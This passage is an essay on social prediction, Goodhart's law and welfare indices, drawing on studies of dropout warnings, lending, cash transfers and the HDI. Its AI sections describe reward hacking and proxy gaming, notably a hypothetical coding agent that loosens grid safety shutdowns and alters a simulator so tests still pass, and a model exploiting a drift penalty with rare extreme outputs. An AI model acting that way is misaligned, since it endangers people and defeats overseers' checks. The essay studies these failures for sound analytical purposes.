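Even a good prediction of the right outcome may change nothing. In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and school size, and labelled students as low, moderate or high risk.

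Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 students. Nearly 97 percent of students rated low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those rated moderate risk and under 70 percent of those rated high risk.

To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. These students were nearly alike, except that those labelled high risk had priority for help such as tutoring and counselling. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ran from −2 to 11.6.

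The system may therefore have had no effect or a large one. Five points is about the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. The estimate is imprecise because only 1,888 students were close enough to the cutoff to be included. It also doesn't show how the label affected students at much higher risk.

The department recommended that schools start with the high-risk students, and about two thirds of districts regularly logged in to see the scores. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools got no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received, so it is hard to tell whether the schools did too little or the help didn't work.

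Labels can also affect how students see themselves. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former student objected that with such a label "you're not even giving them a chance". Perdomo and colleagues' estimate would include any discouragement the label causes among students near the cutoff, but cannot separate it from the benefits of extra help.

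A system can also be more accurate for a group and still treat it worse, as these scores show. They were too low for everyone, but especially for white students. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80 percent, white students had scores of about 35 percent and other students about 60 percent. The scores were more accurate for the non-white students, but a school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have helped white students before non-white students with the same graduation rate.

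Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have targeted help just as well using only information about schools and districts. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts, and within a school, the available data on individual students were of little use in predicting who would graduate. The researchers assume that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate, and they caution against applying their argument to places as different as New York City.

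Perdomo and colleagues report that a randomised trial of similar warning systems in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no change in suspensions or in the share of students with low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), however, cites the same trial as evidence that the systems can also reduce course failure.

An accurate prediction of who is at risk may not identify who would benefit most from help. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, imagines two students who are likely to leave college, one because of bad grades and the other to run a start-up that already has investors. Tutoring would help the first far more. To choose between them, a college needs to estimate how much tutoring would help each, which requires evidence about similar students who did and did not receive it.

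### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

A decision can also change what a model has to predict next time. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Liu and colleagues, models this for lending. Borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. The paper evaluates a lending policy by the average change in each group's scores.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 100. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. Of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 20 have an 80 percent chance and 60 have a 40 percent chance. The lender approves the safest applicants first.

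| Loans made | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20 | +7 |
| 40 | +11 |
| 80 | −5 |

If a bank loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it needs applicants to have at least an 83 percent chance of repaying. In a group of 100 applicants where only 20 meet that threshold, the bank makes 20 loans, although lending to the next 20 applicants would help the group. But if the bank approves 80 percent of a richer group, demographic parity would require it to make 80 loans to the poorer group too, which would leave that group worse off than if nobody in it had borrowed.

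Liu and colleagues ran simulations based on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003 and found that demographic parity lowered the expected scores of Black borrowers. Maximising profit did not lower them, and neither did equal opportunity, a rule that approves the same share of those who would repay in each group.

The effect of a lending rule depends on how borrowers' circumstances change. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated many rounds of lending under different assumptions. Demographic parity harmed the advantaged group at first but eventually left both groups better off. These simulations did not track real borrowers.

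A credit score is also only a proxy for financial well-being, as *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) notes. Someone who borrowed for an urgent operation and later defaulted would have a lower score but might still be glad of the loan.

None of this counts against accurate predictions of repayment, since a lender needs them to avoid harming borrowers.

### Better predictions or more help

An employment office with extra money could improve its predictions of who will struggle to find work, or hire more advisers and help more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare these options with the prediction-access ratio:

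PAR = (gain from a small increase in capacity) / (gain from a small improvement in prediction)

Here the gain is the increase in the share of the worst-off people whom the office reaches. Capacity is the share of all jobseekers it can see, and the quality of prediction is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. If the ratio is 2, adding a percentage point of capacity reaches twice as many additional worst-off people as adding a percentage point of R², so expanding capacity is the better investment unless it costs more than twice as much.

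A model trained on records of 274,515 German jobseekers predicted how long they would be out of work with an R² of only 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15 percent of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. If an employment office used the model to choose 10 percent of jobseekers to see, it would reach 28 percent of these long-term cases. It would reach 56 percent by seeing 25 percent of jobseekers, and three quarters by seeing about 40 percent.

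Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which outcomes and errors follow bell curves. They prove that the ratio is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the office has no more places than there are people in need. Better prediction matters most when the office is choosing almost at random or its choices are nearly perfect. The German data broadly fitted this pattern.

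Hiring advisers isn't always better value. A point of R² and a point of capacity aren't directly comparable, and an office may be able to improve its software once but must pay advisers every year. When capacity costs four times as much as prediction, better prediction is the better buy in more situations.

The answer also depends on how the government measures welfare. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) simulates cash transfers using a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. The government could spend $13 on surveying a household to estimate how poor it was, or $100 on a transfer. The simulation starts from a typical programme that had surveyed 20 percent of households and could pay transfers to 5 percent of households.

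If the aim was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, a small increase in capacity helped far more than a similar increase in the number of surveys. But it also cost about eight times as much, so the programme was already dividing its money well between capacity and surveys.

The researchers then gave more weight to the poorest households, using a formula in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household living on half as much. They now advised a new programme to spend much of its initial budget on surveys, because the weighted measure makes it very important which poor households get the money. This is unimportant when everyone below the poverty line counts equally. The value of a better prediction therefore depended on the view of welfare behind the programme.

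Predictions often don't need to be very precise to support good decisions. In the German data, a jobseeker's past dealings with the employment agency supplied most of the useful information. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) finds that very rough estimates of who benefits can lead to nearly the best possible choices. Waiting for more data also has a downside. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) models the trade-off between acting early on weak evidence and acting later on better evidence.

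Researchers also disagree about whether to select individuals or whole neighbourhoods for help. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a model by Shirali and colleagues in which selecting individuals is better only when inequality between areas is low and the budget is high. If most of the need is in a few places, knowing where people live is nearly enough to identify who needs help.

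*Beyond Eviction Prediction* (Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to individual predictions. In its simulation, caseworkers who used risk scores to decide which properties to visit reached more properties at risk of eviction in the same amount of time than caseworkers who chose by neighbourhood or by recent evictions.

*Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) tries to reconcile the two results. Shirali and colleagues left out how the cost of each visit depends on where the at-risk homes are. Inequality in St Louis, even with its highly segregated neighbourhoods, may also be lower than what counts as high in a mathematical model.

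### Where better predictions could improve results

The gains could be large. Narayanan quotes a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm replaced judges' decisions about whom to detain before trial. The algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

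The simulation doesn't show how much risk justifies detaining someone. Narayanan reports that Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Their answers implied that detention is justified only for people who are extremely likely to commit a serious crime, and no existing tool can identify such people. An algorithm could therefore make better choices than judges and still detain people who should be free.

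Stronger evidence comes from Sierra Leone, where the government used machine learning to help allocate essential medicines. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) reports a pilot in five randomly selected districts. Consumption of the medicines rose by 19 percent, according to a statistical comparison with other districts. The government then extended the system nationwide, and it now covers an estimated 2 million women and young children.

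Medicine consumption is still a proxy for health, because medicine helps only if the right patients take it. But unlike test accuracy, it measures what happened after people acted on the predictions.

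## What happens to a proxy when it becomes a target

Some proxies are poor from the start, such as the cost of care as a measure of illness, but others work well until someone bases choices or rewards on them. After Sierra Leone's government began using a model to allocate medicines, people consumed more of them, which was a good sign that the model was helping. Higher consumption would have been a weaker sign if the government had paid clinics for every dose, because clinics could then have made money by giving medicine to people who didn't need it.

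Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. It comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points to a closely related law named after the social scientist Donald Campbell. Under Campbell's law, the more people base decisions on a social indicator, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The best-known version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. Many people attribute this version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the wording and Strathern with making it popular.

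Goodhart's law is about a number that stops being informative. Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity the number measures. If a school drills its pupils for a test, its scores become misleading and its teaching gets worse. Strathern's version of Goodhart's law allows no exceptions, and it is false as a universal rule.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which pressure can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

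"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" calls one kind of proxy failure regressional. When someone selects by an imperfect measure, the top scorers are partly good and partly lucky. A bank that tries 50 models on the same few hundred past loans and keeps the most accurate one will usually find it less accurate on new loans.

Extremal failures occur because a relationship that holds over the ordinary range may not hold outside it. Suppose an economist learns from ordinary towns that people with higher incomes tend to live better, and then looks for the place with the highest average income. That place might be a mining camp, where people earn a lot by working twelve-hour shifts far from their families.

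Causal failures occur when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't increase the good it stands for. Good health may explain part of the link between income and satisfaction, but people who raise their income by working longer hours don't become healthier. National income is a clearer example because it leaves out unpaid work in the home. If two neighbours paid each other for childcare, national income would rise, but the children would get the same care as before.

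The last mechanism, adversarial failure, involves people with aims of their own. For example, a self-employed person applying for a means-tested benefit has a reason to understate their income. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. It is named after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras.

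*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional case doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. Every imperfect measure is subject to regressional failure, so including it makes Goodhart's law sound universal, even though this mechanism does the least harm.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

Suppose an agency wants to fund the best of 1,000 training courses and ranks them by a score:

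proxy = good + error

The good is how much the course helps people. The error is independent of the good, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1.

The highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 4.6 on average. Because the good and the error vary equally, each accounts for half of that, so the good of the winning course is about 2.3. An agency that could see the good directly would find a course with about 3.2. Choosing by the proxy therefore achieves about 70 percent of what is possible, far better than the average of 0 from choosing at random.

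The agency would be wrong to believe the score of 4.6, but it could easily correct the mistake. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, because someone who knows roughly how large the errors are can estimate how much of a high score is luck. The agency could also test the winner again, and the second score would average about 2.3 because the luck in the first would not carry over.

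Searching harder continues to help. The best of a million courses would score about 6.9, with a good of about 3.4. Among the very top courses, the score becomes less and less correlated with the good, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that this correlation fades extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the pattern "benign" because the good keeps rising even as the correlation goes to zero. They show that this can hold even when the good and the error are related, as long as both are normally distributed and the good varies more than the error.

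### When a few errors are enormous

The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the agency's scores are usually exactly right, but each course has a one in 1,000 chance of a clerical slip that adds between 100 and 10,000 points. The table shows the average good of the top-scoring course.

| Courses to choose from | Normal error in every score | Rare but enormous error |
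|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With up to 100 courses there is probably no slip, and the second kind of score is the better guide. There will be about ten slips among 10,000 courses, so the agency picks the course with the largest slip, and that course is no better on average than one chosen at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the good, and extreme values of the good are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, then selecting ever higher scores eventually yields only the average amount of the good. If the error is light-tailed and independent, the amount of the good keeps rising as long as higher amounts are possible.

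El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection on the proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They explain the strong form using a goal whose value lies between 0 and 1 and a proxy whose error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern. Under a power law, errors above a threshold exceed it on average by the same proportion, say a third, whatever the threshold.

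Suppose a course's score is its good plus an error, and it needs a score of 10 to qualify. A useless course, with a good of 0, needs an error of at least 10, and such errors average 13.3. A course with a good of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and those average 12, so its average score is 13. Among the courses that qualify, the useless ones score higher on average, so choosing from the top of the list makes things worse.

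El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with errors of this kind, a proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 with the good could become counterproductive when used to select a group smaller than the top 49 percent. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold would be the top 14 percent. These figures assume that the good can vary only within fixed limits. If the good has an even heavier tail than the error, a very high score is a very reliable sign of quality.

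In the worst case in their paper, the proxy's errors are largest where the good is lowest. Selecting further on the proxy can then make the outcome arbitrarily bad. Company accounts may be like this, since a firm close to bankruptcy has the most to gain from inventing profits.

### Growth figures and poverty scores

People also change numbers on purpose. In 2022 the economist Luis Martínez compared official GDP figures with satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows and is hard for a government to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 3 percent would be reported as about 4 percent.

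Night-time light is also a proxy, and its link with output could differ between countries without any manipulation. But differences in economic structure and level of development did not explain the gap. The gap was also wider where governments had stronger reasons to exaggerate or faced weaker checks, as would be expected if they were manipulating the figures.

Officials can also manipulate individual households' poverty scores. Colombia gave each household a score based on an interview, and households below a cutoff qualified for social programmes. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover reported in 2011 that scores suddenly began to bunch just below the cutoff at about the time local officials received the scoring formula, a pattern that real poverty would not produce. The bunching was greater in municipalities with close mayoral elections.

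Officials who know the formula can work backwards from the score they want, which complicates the resourcists' case for publicity. But publicity also helps expose those who do, because anyone who can see the scores can spot the bunching.

### Effort moves to the measured task

People can distort a measure without cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In a simple case with one measured task,

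pay = fixed wage + bonus rate × measured result

The usual argument against large bonuses is that the measured result depends partly on luck, so a higher bonus rate makes the worker's income riskier. Holmstrom and Milgrom add another argument, which applies even if the measurement is perfect. They assume that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on any other. A worker who cares only about pay will then spend every hour on the task with the bonus.

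Suppose a teacher spends 20 hours a week on skills that an exam tests and 20 on things it doesn't test, such as curiosity and clear speech. In this invented example, the benefit to pupils is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each, or 8.9. A bonus for exam results then persuades the teacher to work 45 hours, all on tested skills. The benefit falls to 6.7, even though the teacher is working harder and the exam results have improved. Most teachers care about their pupils and would shift their time less than this, but the bonus still encourages them to shift it.

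Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses. The harder it is to measure a worker's other tasks, the weaker the bonus for the measured task should be. They think this helps explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a fixed wage.

Their other remedy is to divide the work. One teacher could teach basic skills and earn a bonus for exam results, while another taught reasoning for a fixed wage. This works only if the tasks can be separated, but a good teacher may develop pupils' curiosity while teaching them fractions.

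### Goods left out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that changes the world to raise a score. The score covers only some of the things people care about, but all of them, whether scored or not, draw on shared resources. The paper proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every good left out of the score will be at its lowest possible level.

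As long as a good left out of the score is above its minimum, the machine can raise the score by reducing that good a little and using the freed resources to increase a good included in the score. In a final state, therefore, every left-out good is at its minimum.

A further theorem shows that overall value eventually falls below any level, however low, if at least one good left out of the proxy can fall far enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one reason the second condition might hold, because each further gain in a counted good is worth less while what is sacrificed for it is worth more.

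The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the health of the community, but the system maximises only the first two. Total value is the sum of the amounts of these four goods. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100, and no amount can fall below zero. The states below are invented to fit these rules.

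| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Community | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system helps, because the site had neglected revenue and engagement. Owners who checked halfway would find that both the proxy and total value had risen, and might reasonably decide to continue.

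The theorem depends on the goods competing with each other. A cure that lets people return to work raises both income and health, so a government that pursued it to raise income would not sacrifice health. But a government that pushed GDP as high as it could would eventually have to take time away from sleep, friends and unpaid care.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, produced this kind of crowding-out in a language model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. On 320 test questions, its accuracy fell from 50 to 7 percent. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and as they grew longer, the limit cut off the answer line at the end. The share of responses with a proper answer fell from 90 to 11 percent. Of the roughly 35 proper answers that remained, 66 percent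 were right, so the model may not have become any worse at law.

Sahoo and Shenk present this as an example of Goodhart's law. But the reward had almost no correlation with correctness at any stage of training, so it was never a good proxy that failed once it was optimized. The experiment is better evidence for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's point, because the model was not rewarded for giving an answer and other content crowded answers out. The researchers also could not rule out that the model had learned to avoid committing itself.

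### Reward models and more capable systems

Earlier experiments showed a useful proxy failing when it was optimised too hard. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between answers to predict which answers they will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for human judges. As they optimised harder against the proxy reward model, its score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

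A reward model may, for example, learn to favour length if informative answers tend to be long. Training a language model against it would then produce longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which models in 2022 could not do.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what would happen if an extremely capable system found the best possible plan for a fixed objective based only on outcomes. They compare this system with two baselines. An untrained system acts more or less at random, which is useless but mostly harmless. A highly capable system with an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between these baselines.

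In one example, a coding agent manages the software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the settings that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could not have gotten these changes accepted. The designers could forbid this trick once they thought of it, but there may be too many others to list.

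Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ D / a

Here a is the highest probability that a capable system could give to any single outcome by trying to bring it about. D reflects how hard it is to pick out an acceptable outcome. The division by a is needed because a particular good outcome may be out of the system's reach, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

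How alarming this is depends on the numbers. Suppose the best conceivable outcome has a value of 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and the baseline term for an arbitrary goal is 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photo files. If a is one in a trillion, it needs at least 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues think the realistic figure is far higher. They suggest that describing one outcome of a coding agent's work could take terabytes and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, though nobody has measured any of these quantities.

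The theorem also assumes that we can't infer how much people value one outcome from how much they value any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes, but they still assume that we can't make such inferences from one group to another. Human preferences are more closely related than that. Someone who objects to a blackout in Leeds will object to one in Lyon, and probably to a water shortage as well. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of this to later work, and until someone provides it, the theorem is better read as a description of how catastrophe could happen than as a forecast.

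They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount which, when optimised to some limited degree, does better than the untrained system, provided that some of the best default ways of behaving may turn out better than others. A flawed objective can therefore be useful for a system of limited ability but disastrous for a more capable one. The theorem shows that a safe and useful level of optimisation exists, but not how to find it.

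### Whether every proxy fails

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that failure is the likely default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation. No formal objective captures exactly what its developers want, and no training process satisfies its objective exactly. Unless developers can describe these gaps mathematically, they cannot tell whether the gaps are the kind that lead to collapse, or find the breaking point in advance. Maier and colleagues conclude that people should limit how far they optimise such systems.

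Being unable to rule out heavy-tailed errors is a good reason for caution where a mistake would be irreversible, but it does not show that the errors are heavy-tailed or that every proxy fails. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, more selection keeps helping. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They caution that the errors are probably not independent of quality, and that future reward models could be different.

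A proxy should remain reliable as a target if its errors are modest and unrelated to the good it stands for, if the easiest way to raise it is to do what people want, and if the goods it omits don't compete with the ones it counts. The number of buses with ramps comes close to meeting these conditions. A council that made this its target would mostly have to fit ramps, an inspector could check them, and a miscounted bus would change the total by only one. But the money for ramps might still come out of something more important, such as repairs to the station lifts.

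Accuracy on fresh cases also remains a good proxy when predictions cannot change what they predict. A weather forecaster can safely choose the most accurate of many models, after allowing for luck. Choosing the model with the best score is riskier when people respond to the system. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated recommendation algorithms in a test that underestimated how far users' tastes would shift towards what they had already seen. Across 100,000 algorithms, test scores correlated at 0.8 with real performance. Yet the algorithm with the highest test score had a real performance of 986, while the best algorithm reached 56,539.

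Income is harder to defend as a target than as a measure. People have little reason to lie about their income in a research survey, but they have good reason to lie when a benefit depends on their answer.

### Remedies

Audits can detect scores inflated by luck or manipulation. They are most useful for the top scorers, where these errors are concentrated, and they need evidence that the people being measured cannot easily change, such as satellite images. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a state test in 1989. An audit of the results would have caught the cheating, but it would find nothing wrong in a school that ran the test honestly and had stopped teaching anything the test didn't cover.

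Using several measures helps if their errors are independent. If the agency averaged four scores for each course, the top-scoring course of the 1,000 would have a good of about 2.9 instead of 2.3. If errors are rare but enormous, the median of three scores is safer than the average, because two scores would have to be badly wrong at once to distort it. If each score had a one in 1,000 chance of such an error, that would happen to about three courses in a million. Neither method helps if all the scores leave out the same thing, or if people can learn to coach for all of them.

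People can also optimise less. In the example with clerical slips, an agency that looked at only 100 courses would do almost twice as well as one that looked at 1,000. But it is hard to know when to stop, and if errors are normally distributed, stopping early would waste a real gain. AI developers often limit optimisation by penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty is unreliable when errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave as before almost all the time and very occasionally produce something with an extremely high score. This would greatly raise its average reward and keep the penalty small without improving its work. Capping the reward would remove the benefit of such extreme scores.

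Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to protect goods that the objective leaves out. One is to forbid the machine to change anything its objective omits, which is hard when nobody can list everything that matters. The other is to keep revising the objective so that it covers whatever people currently care about most. In their model, revising the objective steadily improves outcomes if the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often people make revisions, and never prevents them from doing so. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state.

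A government could similarly revise its poverty formula every few years, before officials learned to exploit it. But each revision would create a break in the record, like the breaks that make the American figures on life satisfaction so hard to interpret.

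## Whether the things that matter can be combined into one number

A government that judges progress by several measures is harder to mislead than one that looks only at income, but the measures sometimes conflict. If incomes rise while life expectancy falls, someone has to decide whether the country is doing better. A dashboard lists the measures side by side and leaves that judgement to readers, while an index uses a formula to combine them into a single number.

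### Whether every decision implies an index

Fleurbaey thinks governments need both a dashboard of separate measures and a single index. Ministers who have only a dashboard must still choose between policies. If their choices are consistent, they reflect a ranking of outcomes that a single number could express, so the ministers are in effect using an unwritten index.

Suppose a health minister rejects a programme that would add a year to people's lives for £2,000 each, but approves another that adds a year for £6,000. If only money and length of life matter, this is a mistake, because swapping the programmes would add the same year and save £4,000 a person. To avoid such mistakes, the minister must approve every programme below some price per year of life and reject all those above it. That price is the weight on life expectancy, even if nobody states it.

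Fleurbaey also thinks an index is of little use without a dashboard, because when the number falls, people want to know which part fell and what they can do about it. But he would choose the index first, based on a theory of what matters, then break it into its parts to build the dashboard. Statisticians who start with a list of domains usually have no principled way to combine them, so they choose weights for convenience.

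### Partial rankings

Sen has long argued that a ranking can be useful without being complete. Even if reasonable people disagree about the weights, a government can rank one situation above another when the first scores higher under every reasonable set of weights, and leave the other pairs unranked.

Suppose three regions have these scores out of 100, and everyone agrees that health should have between 40 and 60 percent of the weight.

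| | Health | Education | Index if health has 40% | Index if health has 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 60 | 68 | 72 |
| South | 70 | 50 | 58 | 62 |
| West | 55 | 80 | 70 | 65 |

South comes last with any weights in that range, so a government that wants to help the worst-off region knows where to spend the money. It can't say whether North or West is doing better, but it may never need to. A single index with equal weights would put North 2.5 points ahead of West without showing that their order depends on the weights.

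Fleurbaey defends a single formula by citing a theorem of the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson. Anyone who thinks that improving one person's situation always improves society must rely on some ranking of how people are doing. But a partial ranking is enough, because it can count every such improvement as progress without ranking changes that help some people and hurt others.

### Goods that may not be comparable

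Some philosophers think that even someone who knows all the facts and has settled views cannot rank certain goods. A student, for example, might think neither law nor music would be the better career. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year for lawyers would make law the better choice. It probably wouldn't, which suggests that the careers are not equal but hard or impossible to compare.

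A government might give up plans for a hospital to build a theatre, and later give up the theatre for a slightly worse hospital. Each choice is defensible, but together they leave the public with a worse hospital than the one originally planned. The government can avoid this by refusing any plan that is worse than one it has already turned down, so it doesn't need a complete ranking before it starts. But each choice limits the later ones, so after many decisions it will have built up something close to a ranking anyway. Fleurbaey is right that a long series of consistent decisions looks like a ranking afterwards, but it doesn't follow that the ranking existed beforehand, or that statisticians could have discovered it.

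Other goods seem too important to trade off. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the United Nations' High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, acknowledges that violations such as torture and forced disappearances "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics". A government can rule out any policy that involves such violations and use an index to compare the rest. This works for things a government can refuse to do, but less well for preventing crimes by other people, because the government has to limit its police budget, and in setting that limit it weighs safety against something else.

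### The price of a year of life

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the best-known alternative to GDP, the Human Development Index, since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person. Since 2010 the formula has been

HDI = (H × S × Y)^(1/3)

H, S and Y are the scores for health, schooling and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If L is life expectancy and y is income per person, then

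H = (L − lowest L) / (highest L − lowest L)

Y = (ln(y) − ln(lowest y)) / (ln(highest y) − ln(lowest y))

where "lowest" and "highest" are fixed limits. The three scores have equal weight, which sounds neutral. But anyone who puts income and life expectancy into one index also puts a price on a year of life, namely the extra income that would make up for losing it. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a 1 percent rise in any of them counts the same. An extra year raises H by a proportion of 1/(L − lowest L), and an extra dollar raises Y by a proportion of 1/(y × ln(y / lowest y)). Dividing one by the other gives

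price of a year = y × ln(y / lowest y) / (L − lowest L)

The 2010 Human Development Index used lower limits of 20 years for life expectancy and $163 for annual income per person. Zimbabwe had a life expectancy of 47 years and an income of about $176 per person, so an extra year of life expectancy there would have raised its score about as much as an extra 50 cents of annual income per person.

*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011) calculates the price that the index implicitly puts on an extra year of life expectancy in every country, measured in yearly income per person. The price ranged from $0.51 in Zimbabwe to about $9,000 in the richest countries, and was $5.51 in Liberia. Zimbabwe could therefore have raised its score on the index with a policy that added 52 cents to each person's yearly income and cut life expectancy by a year. The price in the richest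 country was over 17,000 times the price in the poorest, although its income was only 460 times as high.

UNDP surely didn't intend this. Until 2010 it took the ordinary average of the three scores, and critics objected that a high score on one could fully make up for a low score on another. Multiplying the scores makes the lowest one matter most. Zimbabwe's lowest score was for income, which was so close to the lower limit that an extra dollar raised that score by about 7 percent. With an ordinary average and the same limits, a year of life would have been worth about 10 percent of income in every country, or about $18 in Zimbabwe.

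UNDP's Francisco Rodríguez replied that such prices were irrelevant to the index and that it was incorrect to calculate them. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) rightly pointed out that Rodríguez also defended the new formula for making it harder to substitute one good for another, which is a claim about trade-offs. But *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Ravallion's own preferred formula gives more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but less sensible rankings of countries.

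An index based on economic theory still has this problem. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, measure a country's welfare by the share of American consumption that would make living as a random person in the United States as attractive as living as a random person in that country. France's GDP per person was 67 percent of the American figure in 2005, but its welfare by this measure was 92 percent, because the French lived longer, worked less and had more equal consumption.

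For the poorest countries, however, the method gives surprisingly little weight to early death. It assumes that a year lived in severe poverty adds little to a person's welfare, so losing 30 such years lowers measured welfare only slightly. Jones and Klenow say this "seems extreme", and show that valuing the lost years at the American level makes the loss much larger. Some people think a year of life should count the same wherever someone lives it, while others think it is worth more when the life is better. Anyone building an index has to choose between these views, and statistics can't show which is right.

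UNDP's latest report, *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, shows that the global Human Development Index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Outside the pandemic years, this was the slowest progress since the index began. For a country with a life expectancy of 73 and an index of 0.75, a rise of 0.001 is equivalent to about 11 extra weeks of life expectancy.

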